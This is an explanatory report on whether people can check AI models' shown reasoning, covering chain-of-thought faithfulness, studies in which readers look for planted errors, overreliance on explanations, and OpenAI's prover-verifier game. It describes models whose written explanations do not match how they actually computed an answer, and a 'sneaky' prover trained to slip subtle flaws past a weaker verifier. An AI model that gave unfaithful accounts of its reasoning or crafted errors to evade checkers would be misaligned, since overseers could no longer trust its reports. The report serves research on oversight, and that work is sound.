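# Whether people can check AI systems that show their reasoning, as tasks and software grow more complex

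## What it means to check work that an AI system shows

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually respond to a request with text that contains more than an answer. A model that solves a mathematical problem writes out its steps. A research assistant built on such a model attaches citations, a coding agent delivers test results with its program, and some systems now write proofs in a formal language that other software can check line by line. In this report, "shown work" means anything a system offers in support of its answer. People use it to decide whether to accept the answer, sometimes on questions they could not have settled themselves. How well this works depends on the system, the reader and the amount of material.

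Much of the work that AI systems show is a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its final answer (also called a chain of thought). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a sequence of steps, where a step is a stretch of text between breaks. The model generates each step from the original request and everything it has already written, so an early mistake can carry through to the end.

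Suppose a model is asked how much Sara spends if she buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each. It writes that the apples cost $8, the oranges cost $6 and the total is $14. Anyone can check this in a few seconds. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this problem to show a model how to plant a single natural-looking error in a correct solution. In the altered version, the oranges cost $5 instead of $6, and the total is $13. Its last line, $8 + $5 = $13, is correct arithmetic, so a reader who checks only that line will find nothing wrong.

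### Answer, argument and origin

A reader of Sara's bill might want to know whether the answer is right, whether the argument for it is valid, or whether the model actually reached the answer that way. These questions can have different answers, though nobody bothers to separate them when the bill is for four apples and two oranges. Much confusion about what shown work is good for comes from treating them as the same question.

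A right answer can rest on a bad argument. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this example in a catalogue of right answers that a small model reached by unsound routes. In another of their examples, a solver gets x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of x, so the final answer is still right. They also found "miracle steps", where a derivation goes nowhere and the correct expression then appears without justification. To see whether stronger models had the same fault, they assembled 32 questions on which every right answer they had seen from the small model was unsound. They counted 4 unsound solutions out of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models of 2025. Because they picked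 the questions for this fault, those figures are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

A plausible explanation for the miracle steps is that the model sometimes already had the answer, perhaps from memory, and relied little on the derivation. When Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 likeliest candidates for 83% of the problems that had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The result suggests this explanation is right in some cases, although 64 guesses is a generous allowance.

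A valid argument can reach a wrong answer only if it starts from the wrong place. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can meet that standard while answering a different question from the one asked. Suppose the shop takes $1 off Sara's bill and the model overlooks the discount. Each line of the $14 solution is still correct, but Sara paid $13. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) is a study that generates wrong student solutions to mathematical problems, and its instructions call for errors of this sort. They require every calculation to be correct on its own and put the mistake in the method, for instance in a swapped number or an ignored condition.

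A reasoning trace is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this in terms of the path information takes. What matters in the request should reach the answer through the written reasoning. If it reaches the answer directly instead, the trace is unfaithful, though the reasoning may still look very sensible.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model gave a correct answer and explained a valid method but, as far as the researchers could tell, had not used that method. They examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying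 the 1. The paper also reports a case of faithful reasoning, in which the model's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched an internal step for the square root of 64, and a case of invented reasoning, in which the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number but the researchers found no evidence of any calculation.

Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If a model calculated that two oranges at $3 each cost $5, then added $8 to get $13, a solution showing those steps is faithful but incorrect. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. For Sara's bill, this means replacing $6 with $5 and letting the model finish. If the model now writes $13, it was relying on that line, but if it still writes $14, it probably wasn't.

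The evidence is less clear on harder problems. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when a model internally settles on an answer and compared this with when its trace arrives at one. Across nine models the two often failed to match, most commonly because the trace continued to show reasoning after the model had settled on its answer. All such tests measure faithfulness indirectly because, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, nobody can yet fully interpret what a model computes.

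How much it matters whether a reasoning trace shows how the model actually reached its answer depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know what Sara spent only needs the written argument to be sound. But if the reader wants to know whether a model is pursuing an aim it has not mentioned, the trace must reveal what caused the model's behaviour, and a sound argument that played no part in that behaviour does not help.

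For the first kind of reader, the important property is legibility, which is how well a given reader, in a given time, can follow shown work and tell whether it is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, use the word in roughly this sense and distinguish it from explaining how a model reasoned. Emmons and colleagues use it in a weaker sense, in which a trace can be fully legible even if its reasoning is confused or mistaken, as long as a person can follow it. The $13 solution is legible in the weaker sense, but it is legible in the stronger sense only if the reader notices the oranges.

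### Why checking can be easier than producing

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 on a blackboard without saying a word, and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that the number was not prime, but not what its factors were. Cole said finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays", but checking them by hand took less than an hour, and the audience did not have to trust him or know how he had found them.

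The gap has grown with computers. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number, using a program developed and run with the company's coding agent. The computation took about 4,900 days of graphics processor time. Any laptop can confirm the result with one multiplication.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but a person who sees only the product and has to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors faces the hard problem of finding them. Showing the factors as well makes the task manageable again. At its best, shown work makes a hard check easy in this way. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples ranging from tasks that are easier to check than to do to tasks that are harder to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve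 than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet proposed in one sentence could take years to test.

The easy cases have three things in common. First, they have a clear specification, a statement of what a program or proof has to establish. "Two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is this one" is clear, but people could disagree about nearly every part of "a beneficial diet". Second, the steps are small enough for the reader to judge. Multiplication by hand breaks down into single digits, while a miracle step leaves out a derivation that the reader must supply, which may be as hard as solving the problem. Third, the reader has enough time to check every step. Some of this work can be done in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and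 that a good set of tests does much the same for a program, though somebody has to write correct tests.

A reader needs to find only one bad step to reject an argument, and can often confirm the fault quickly when somebody else points it out. Accepting the argument requires being satisfied with every step, which takes more work as the argument gets longer.

### What length does to a careful reader

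A small model makes the point precise. Suppose shown work has n steps, each wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The work is flawless with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A reader goes through it, catches each wrong step with probability d, and for now never objects to a correct one. A given step draws an objection only if it is wrong and the reader catches it, which has probability pd. So the reader gets to the end without finding anything with probability (1 − pd)<sup>n</sup>. Flawless work always passes, and therefore the chance that work is flawless, given that the reader found nothing, is

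((1 − p) / (1 − pd))<sup>n</sup>.

Let one step in a hundred be wrong and let the reader catch nine errors out of ten.

| Steps | Flawless before reading | Reader finds nothing | Flawless, given that the reader finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.01% | 36% |

The reader catches the same share of errors in every row, but the average number missed, np(1 − d), rises from 0.004 to 0.1 to 1. To be 99% sure that a thousand steps are correct after finding no errors, this reader would have to catch about 999 of every 1,000 errors.

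The values of p and d are only illustrations, but the lengths are realistic. Du and colleagues split the traces of small Qwen3 models on math problems into steps. They counted dozens to over a hundred steps per trace with the models' "thinking" mode off, and hundreds to over a thousand with it on.

Readers also raise false alarms, reporting an error in work that has none. If a reader objects to 1% of correct steps, a flawless argument of 100 steps passes only 0.99<sup>100</sup> of the time, or 37%. Of the arguments that pass, 90% are flawless, about the same as before, but only 15% of all 100-step arguments now pass. Such a reader either rejects most of the good work or learns to dismiss doubts, which lowers d.

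None of the formula's assumptions is quite true, and they bias its result in different directions. Errors are not independent, because they cluster in hard problems and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more work free of errors and gives the reader several chances to notice that the rest is flawed. Assuming independence therefore makes the formula too pessimistic.

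But the reader's misses also cluster, and this can matter far more. A reader who does not understand a technique will miss every misuse of it. In the extreme case, the reader has the same 90% chance of catching all the errors in a piece of work, and otherwise catches none. The last column of the table then drops from 90% to 85% at 100 steps and from 36% to about 0.04% at 1,000. The 36% figure depends on there being about ten errors, each of which the reader has a separate chance to notice.

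The formula also assumes constant attention. People tire, and a fixed amount of time spread over more steps leaves less for each, so the formula makes long work look easier to check than it is. Readers might compensate by skimming routine steps and slowing down at important ones, if they could tell which were which. Du and colleagues describe two steps from one geometry solution, both of which raise the possibility that the model has made an error. They resampled the model's continuations many times and found that one step changed nothing, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. When they asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but well short of what was achievable. This evidence is indirect, since the judges were not people and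 a step can matter without being wrong, but it suggests that readers who skim could miss important steps.

The same geometry solution also shows why the formula's figures are too pessimistic for a reader who cares only about the answer. The formula counts any wrong step as a flaw in the whole solution, but the model may find and fix a mistake later in a long trace. Other mistakes don't affect the answer, like the wrong sign that disappears in an absolute value.

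The formula overstates the chance of catching errors that do not sit in any one step. When the model forgets the discount, no line of Sara's $14 bill is wrong, so a reader who checks only line by line will miss the omission however high d is. The reader can find it only by going back to the question. The formula also doesn't account for errors that a person or a training process has selected because readers miss them. Kirchner and colleagues therefore ask for soundness, which means that incorrect work is rejected even when it is meant to deceive, as well as completeness, which means that correct solutions are produced and accepted.

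### Supervision or unearned confidence

Because there are biases on both sides, arithmetic alone cannot determine how well people check shown work. One of two opposed expectations is that shown work lets people supervise systems that outperform them, much as Cole's audience could judge a factorisation that none of them had found. According to Kirchner and colleagues, the hypothesis that judging is easier than generating is central to many methods of "scalable oversight", the attempt to keep supervision workable as systems become more capable. They hope that training future superhuman models to be more legible will help people evaluate the models' answers.

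The other expectation is that shown work mainly gives people unearned confidence, because the steps look careful and reassured readers don't check them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) offers some early support for this. It compared six formats for presenting reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but simpler step-by-step traces helped them more in verifying the answer. With the preferred formats, participants raised more false alarms on correct traces and had high trust but little willingness to verify.

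Both expectations could be right about different tasks, and the evidence ranges from four-step arithmetic solutions to a formal proof of 17 million lines. If shown work supports supervision, readers who have it should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than readers who see only the answer, including on problems they could not solve themselves. If shown work mostly reassures readers, they will accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. A study that reports only how much people trusted a system, or how often they agreed with it, cannot distinguish these two effects.

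## People looking for errors in short reasoning traces

A simple way to test whether people can check a reasoning trace is to plant an error in one and ask them to find it. Lim and colleagues did this with traces that averaged 3.8 steps. People can read every line of a trace this short several times, so if seeing the reasoning helps them catch mistakes, it should help here.

The researchers started with 140 problems from three standard test sets. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, HotPotQA contains factual questions that require combining several facts, and BBH contains logic and symbol puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered each problem in six formats. The researchers kept only the 27 problems, nine from each set, that it got right in all six, so that no format could look better just because the model was more accurate when using it.

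One format was plain step-by-step text, which GPT-5 wrote after the instruction "let's think step by step". In the plan-then-solve format, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and in another it split the problem into ordered subproblems. A template format applied a stored method for that kind of problem, and a voting format took the majority answer from several sampled solutions. The last format was a direct request for the answer, but the responses must still have contained something like steps, because the researchers planted errors in them too.

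The researchers made 42 flawed versions of the traces for nine of the problems and checked by hand that each contained exactly one planted error. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. In the error-finding task, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with some traces flawed and some correct. For each trace, they could pick the faulty step, answer that there was no error, or say that they could not tell.

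| Format | Noticed a planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms on correct traces | Votes for most helpful format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
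| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Readers flagged 163 of the 173 flawed traces they saw, counting "I cannot determine" as a flag, and the rate was between 92% and 96% in every format. The formats differed in how well readers could locate the error. The percentages for picking the right step leave out readers who did not name a step, but out of all the planted errors, readers located 21 of 24 in plain text (88%), 19 of 26 in ordered subproblems (73%) and 12 of 24 in plan-then-solve (50%).

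Even readers who found the faulty step often could not say what was wrong with it. They chose the correct description in only 43 of 109 cases, and in none of 12 for plan-then-solve. Some of these misses may reflect confusion about the questionnaire's labels, but a reader who senses that a step is wrong without knowing why is poorly placed to dispute a confidently worded answer.

False alarms matter more than the percentages suggest, because errors are probably rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment, where about four traces in ten were flawed. If one trace in ten were flawed, a reader checking 100 plain-text traces at the rates in the table would flag about 9 of the 10 flawed ones and 7 of the 90 correct ones, so a little over half of the alarms would be real. With ordered subproblems, the reader would flag about 9 flawed traces and 19 correct ones, so about two in three alarms would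 be false.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

These percentages rest on very few judgements. For most formats, one changed answer would move the figure by about four or five points, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. If errors were equally easy to locate in plain text and plan-then-solve, the chance of a gap as wide as 21 of 24 against 12 of 24 would be about 1%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. That difference is therefore probably real, although this is one of fifteen possible pairs of formats and was picked out only after the results were known. The difference in false alarms, 2 in 26 against 5 in 24, could easily be luck, because the same test gives about a 24% chance of a gap that wide.

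The formats also contained different kinds of errors. In the HotPotQA problems, the researchers planted errors only in the ordered subproblems and the template format, because those allowed a clean edit. All 24 flawed traces in plain text therefore came from arithmetic and puzzles, while the other two formats also contained factual errors. The published tables pool the three test sets, so it is impossible to tell how much of a difference between formats comes from the questions and how much from the format.

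Another limitation is that each reader saw the same problem six times. Someone who had already read two correct solutions could find the planted error by noticing where the next solution differed, without checking the reasoning. People who ask a chatbot a question usually get only one answer. The participants were also students from courses taught by the lead researcher, they knew that errors were likely, and the paper mentions no time limit. All of this probably made them better at finding errors than an ordinary user.

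The claim that people prefer the formats that serve them worse is weaker than it sounds, because participants preferred plan-then-solve to plain text by only two votes. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, they chose plain text most often (16 of 50), which matches how they performed. The finding about low willingness to verify also needs caution. On the paper's five-point scale, 1 means "I would definitely verify it" and 5 means "I would not verify it". Plan-then-solve had the highest average, at 2.64, and plain text had 2.44. Both averages are on the verifying side of the scale, so participants were reluctant only in relative terms.

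Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step mattered most to the answer, and participants often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format. This matters for long traces because readers have to decide which steps to read closely, and these participants had trouble agreeing on the most important step even with about four to choose from.

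The experiment compared ways of laying out reasoning and had no group that saw only answers, so it cannot show that reasoning traces are useless. The result for plain text is encouraging, since readers located seven of every eight errors and rarely objected to correct work, but it may not hold for longer traces. If readers raised false alarms at the same rate per step, only about 12% of flawless 100-step traces would draw no objection.

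### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Well before chatbots wrote out their reasoning, researchers studied whether explanations help people judge a machine's answers. Much of that work concerned systems that make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person, and many studies found that people decided better when the system explained its recommendation. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was much more accurate than people alone, and also more accurate than people using the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI scored 87%, and people with the AI's help scored 75%. Participants in such a study can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they learn anything from its explanations.

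A harder test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, which Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance. They ran studies with 1,626 online workers, using tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In one task, deciding whether a beer review was positive or negative, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, people were right 88% of the time.

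Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks, which were book reviews and logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 65% of the LSAT questions. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. People agreed with the AI more in both cases, as one would expect if explanations mainly reassure.

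The LSAT questions show how this happens. No automated method could write reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers did. The researcher condensed explanations of the right answers from a preparation book, then made up arguments for the wrong answers, matching them in tone and approximate length. To tell whether one of these arguments was sound, a reader had to work through the question, which the AI was supposed to help with.

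The result was slightly different for book reviews, where explaining the AI's choice improved people's performance by 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, and that participants learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right, whereas users of real systems often never do.

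Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept an AI's wrong answers because they choose to save effort. They measure overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. In their account, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply agree with it, which takes no effort. If reading an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, people will often not read it, and the explanation won't change overreliance. The researchers think this describes most of the earlier experiments.

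To test the idea, the researchers used mazes with four possible exits, because they could change a maze's difficulty while keeping the explanation easy to read. A simulated AI named the exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants saw only this answer, and the other half also saw a highlighted path from the start to the exit. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

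In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so explanations began to help only at a higher difficulty than they expected. Across all five experiments, with 731 people in total, overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money and when the explanation was easier to follow. For example, a line drawn on the maze is much easier to check than a written list of moves ("left, up, right, up").

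Bansal and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues seem to disagree about whether explanations help, but they tested very different kinds of explanation. In the maze task, the simulated AI always showed its path accurately, and a path to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere, so anyone who follows the line will find the fault without solving the maze. Highlighted words in a beer review can't be checked this way, because they can be exactly the words that influenced the AI even when the AI is wrong about the review.

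Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations help people decide well only if they make it possible to verify the answer, which they seldom do. This explains why the maze experiment succeeded and why highlighted words added so little. The book reviews fit the argument slightly less well, because explanations helped somewhat there without proving anything. A strange explanation can still warn people that the answer may be wrong.

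On this view, a short arithmetic trace is closer to the maze than to the beer review, because a reader can check each line without having a method for the whole problem. The same view might also explain why plain text did well in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. A plan gives the reader more to read, but "first find the cost of the apples" can't be right or wrong in the way that a figure like $8 can. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it directly.

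Other ways to reduce overreliance can also make people reject correct recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) pushed people to think harder, for example by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. Someone who rejects everything has zero overreliance but is no use as a checker, so a figure for overreliance means little without one for false alarms.

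### Missing steps and agreeable verdicts

The planted errors in the arithmetic traces were all visible in the text, unlike the discount missing from Sara's bill. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared visible errors with errors of omission. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations had no planted errors. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

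Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the clean explanations, so removing a step raised the rate by only 24 percentage points. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have filled in the missing step without noticing, or thought it too obvious to state, which could account for part of the result. The result is still worrying because omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered explanations they examined from six AI models.

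The study also shows how readers respond when they like the conclusion. Each explanation appeared with either the verdict that matched the label in the source dataset or the opposite verdict. The table gives the percentage of participants who reported an error.

| Explanation | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
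| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People agreed much more with the verdicts that matched the labels, and they reported fewer errors in the reasoning behind them. The difference in reported errors appears in every row, including the clean explanations, and the gaps between clean and flawed explanations are about the same in both columns. This suggests that disliking a verdict makes people more willing to object without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad. Calling all the 27% false alarms may be a little unfair, though, since a reader who is sure a verdict is wrong has some reason to suspect the argument for it.

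Park and colleagues also report that participants who agreed more with a verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). This is weaker evidence than the comparison between verdicts, where the researchers varied which verdict people saw. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement. The researchers say that their findings do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

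Moral questions are unusual because nearly everyone already has an opinion about them. Someone reading the solution to a hard math problem may have no idea what the answer should be, in which case a wrong answer won't prompt them to look more closely. The people who depend most on the shown work may therefore have the fewest reasons to doubt it.

Tone had a smaller effect. Participants reported errors in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording, 40.5% with confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", and 50.4% with hedged wording. These averages appear to include the clean explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some errors. Confident wording made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the system.

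Telling readers what types of error to look for might help them notice missing steps. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, the models caught 31% of the omissions if asked a general question about errors, and 79% if the request described the types of error to look for. The rate of false alarms on clean explanations was 20% in both cases. A request aimed only at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but the models then objected to half of the clean explanations. The study did not try giving human readers a similar list of error types.

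### When the trace is longer

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a reasoning trace and describe what made this difficult. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. One said that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier". Four could not connect conclusions to the premises behind them, because the model kept correcting itself, branching off and returning to earlier points. Participants had few ways to check a claim beyond searching the web or relying on what they already knew. When reading the trace, one judged the plan first, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was in trouble.

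The researchers then built a tool, ReasonDiag, for traces of dozens to over a hundred steps. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web search results and translates logical steps into formulas, which a program uses to test whether the conclusion follows. Suspicious sentences appear in red on a diagram, with lines showing which later steps rely on them.

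To test the error detector, annotators labelled the errors in 13 traces, which contained 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim. The tool found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But only 31% of the sentences the tool marked were errors, compared with 43% for GPT-5, and GPT-5 did better on a standard score that combines the two measures (0.47 against 0.39). Many of the tool's false alarms came from misjudging an early step and then marking the later steps that depended on it.

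Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a user only has to check and dismiss a wrongly marked sentence, but has to search the whole trace for an error the tool misses. This is reasonable if users do check the marked sentences. But most marks are wrong, so users who trust them will reject much sound reasoning. If they stop trusting the marks, they will lose the benefit of the correct ones.

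Whether the tool helps people find errors is still unknown. Sixteen people used it on two traces, one of which had 97 steps, and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. One participant, who rated it lower for explaining errors, said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool works better than reading plain text, but they had no comparison group that read plain text, and they report ratings rather than how many errors people found. In a study by Lim and colleagues, people located errors best in a different format from the one they liked best, so high ratings are weak evidence of better checking.

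## Training models to write solutions that people can check

Experiments with planted errors test the reader, but a developer can also train a model to write solutions in which people notice mistakes. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried this with a prover-verifier game, in which one model writes solutions and a much weaker model checks them. Anil, Zhang and colleagues had proposed such games in 2021 and tested them on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The OpenAI team used the game for worked solutions to school math problems and asked people to judge the solutions.

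### When only the answer counts

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers. The model solved arithmetic word problems like those in GSM8K, a program compared each final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write solutions like those that had reached the right answer. Its accuracy rose sharply. Its solutions also grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

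To measure the effect on readers, the researchers showed solutions from different stages of training to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator or scratch paper. About half the solutions were wrong. The researchers collected nearly 16,000 judgements and left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they came from the starting model, which had learned from human-written math. They were slower with the trained model's solutions and, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

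The test may exaggerate the damage a little. The researchers asked contractors to judge the whole solution, but seem to have scored those judgments by whether the final answer was right. A contractor who rejected a garbled solution that happened to end in the right number would then have been marked wrong. Some of the drop may also come from length alone, because three long solutions are hard to read in 45 seconds.

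Later work points the same way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compared several ways of training a model and found that rewarding only correct answers gave the least legible traces. However, these traces scored only 2.1 points below the untrained model's, and an AI model rated how easy they were to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* found that traces from the highest-performing models were among the least useful to weaker models trying to finish the same task.

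### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues state completeness and soundness as formal conditions. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. The prover π writes the solutions. The verifier v gives each solution a score, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject.

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1. The prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts the solution.
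- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. The verifier rejects every wrong solution that any such model could write.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so both conditions have to hold. Real models can't meet either condition exactly, so the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that usually accepted the prover's correct solutions but rarely accepted wrong solutions written to deceive it.

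Under both definitions, whether a solution is correct depends only on its final answer. A solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 counts as correct, and a sound verifier can accept it. The training can therefore push a model towards solutions whose wrong answers are easy to spot, but it doesn't directly penalise a bad argument for a right answer.

### How the game works

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers trained each model on a different half of the training problems.

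In one problem from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. A deceptive solution from the first round of the game correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then gives 5 × 9 as 36.

Each round starts with the verifier. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right (z⁺) and one wrong (z⁻), and learns to give the right one a higher score V. Training reduces the loss

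−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

If the verifier scores the correct solution 2 points above the one that ends in 36, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the correct solution 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the verifier more. A small extra term keeps the scores centred near zero.

The prover then trains against this verifier. It is a single model, instructed either to be helpful and explain a correct solution, or to be sneaky and slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out. It writes a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. The reward depends on this adjusted score, the role and the final answer.

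| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, above-average score | plus the score | minus the score |
| Wrong answer, above-average score | minus the score | plus the score |
| Average or below-average score | −1 | −1 |

If the verifier rates the solution ending in 36 as unusually convincing, the sneaky prover earns a positive reward and produces more like it. In the next round, some of these solutions join the verifier's training data as examples of wrong work. The same kind of error then stops convincing the verifier, and the sneaky prover has to produce a different one. By round 3, its solution to the Shawna problem multiplied 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age, then multiplied by 5 again to get 75. The arithmetic is correct, but the solution uses "five times" where the problem says "three times". Both models start each round from their original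 state, and only the verifier's training data changes.

Even a correct solution in the helpful role can get the −1 for unconvincing work. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles under that reward, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover's writing without checking any math. With the reward in the table, a very small model could at first tell the two roles' solutions apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it was close to guessing.

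The paper also analyses an idealised game in which the verifier moves first and the prover then makes its best reply. The game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy. The paper proves that every such equilibrium has completeness and soundness, and that any prover and verifier with both properties can form one. If the verifier gave a wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would do better by writing that solution, and the verifier would then be making an avoidable mistake.

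The theorem does not ensure that a weak verifier can reach an equilibrium, that training will find one, or that people will be able to follow the solutions. Its proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions and assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. A verifier that already knew all the answers could do that, however unreadable the solutions were. If the method makes solutions easier to follow, that is because the verifier is weak in ways that resemble a hurried person, and only an experiment can show whether it is.

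### What the training achieved

Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's human-like solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Training for correctness alone had failed to keep solutions this legible as accuracy rose. The main reason to take the method seriously is that what helped a small model also helped people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues.

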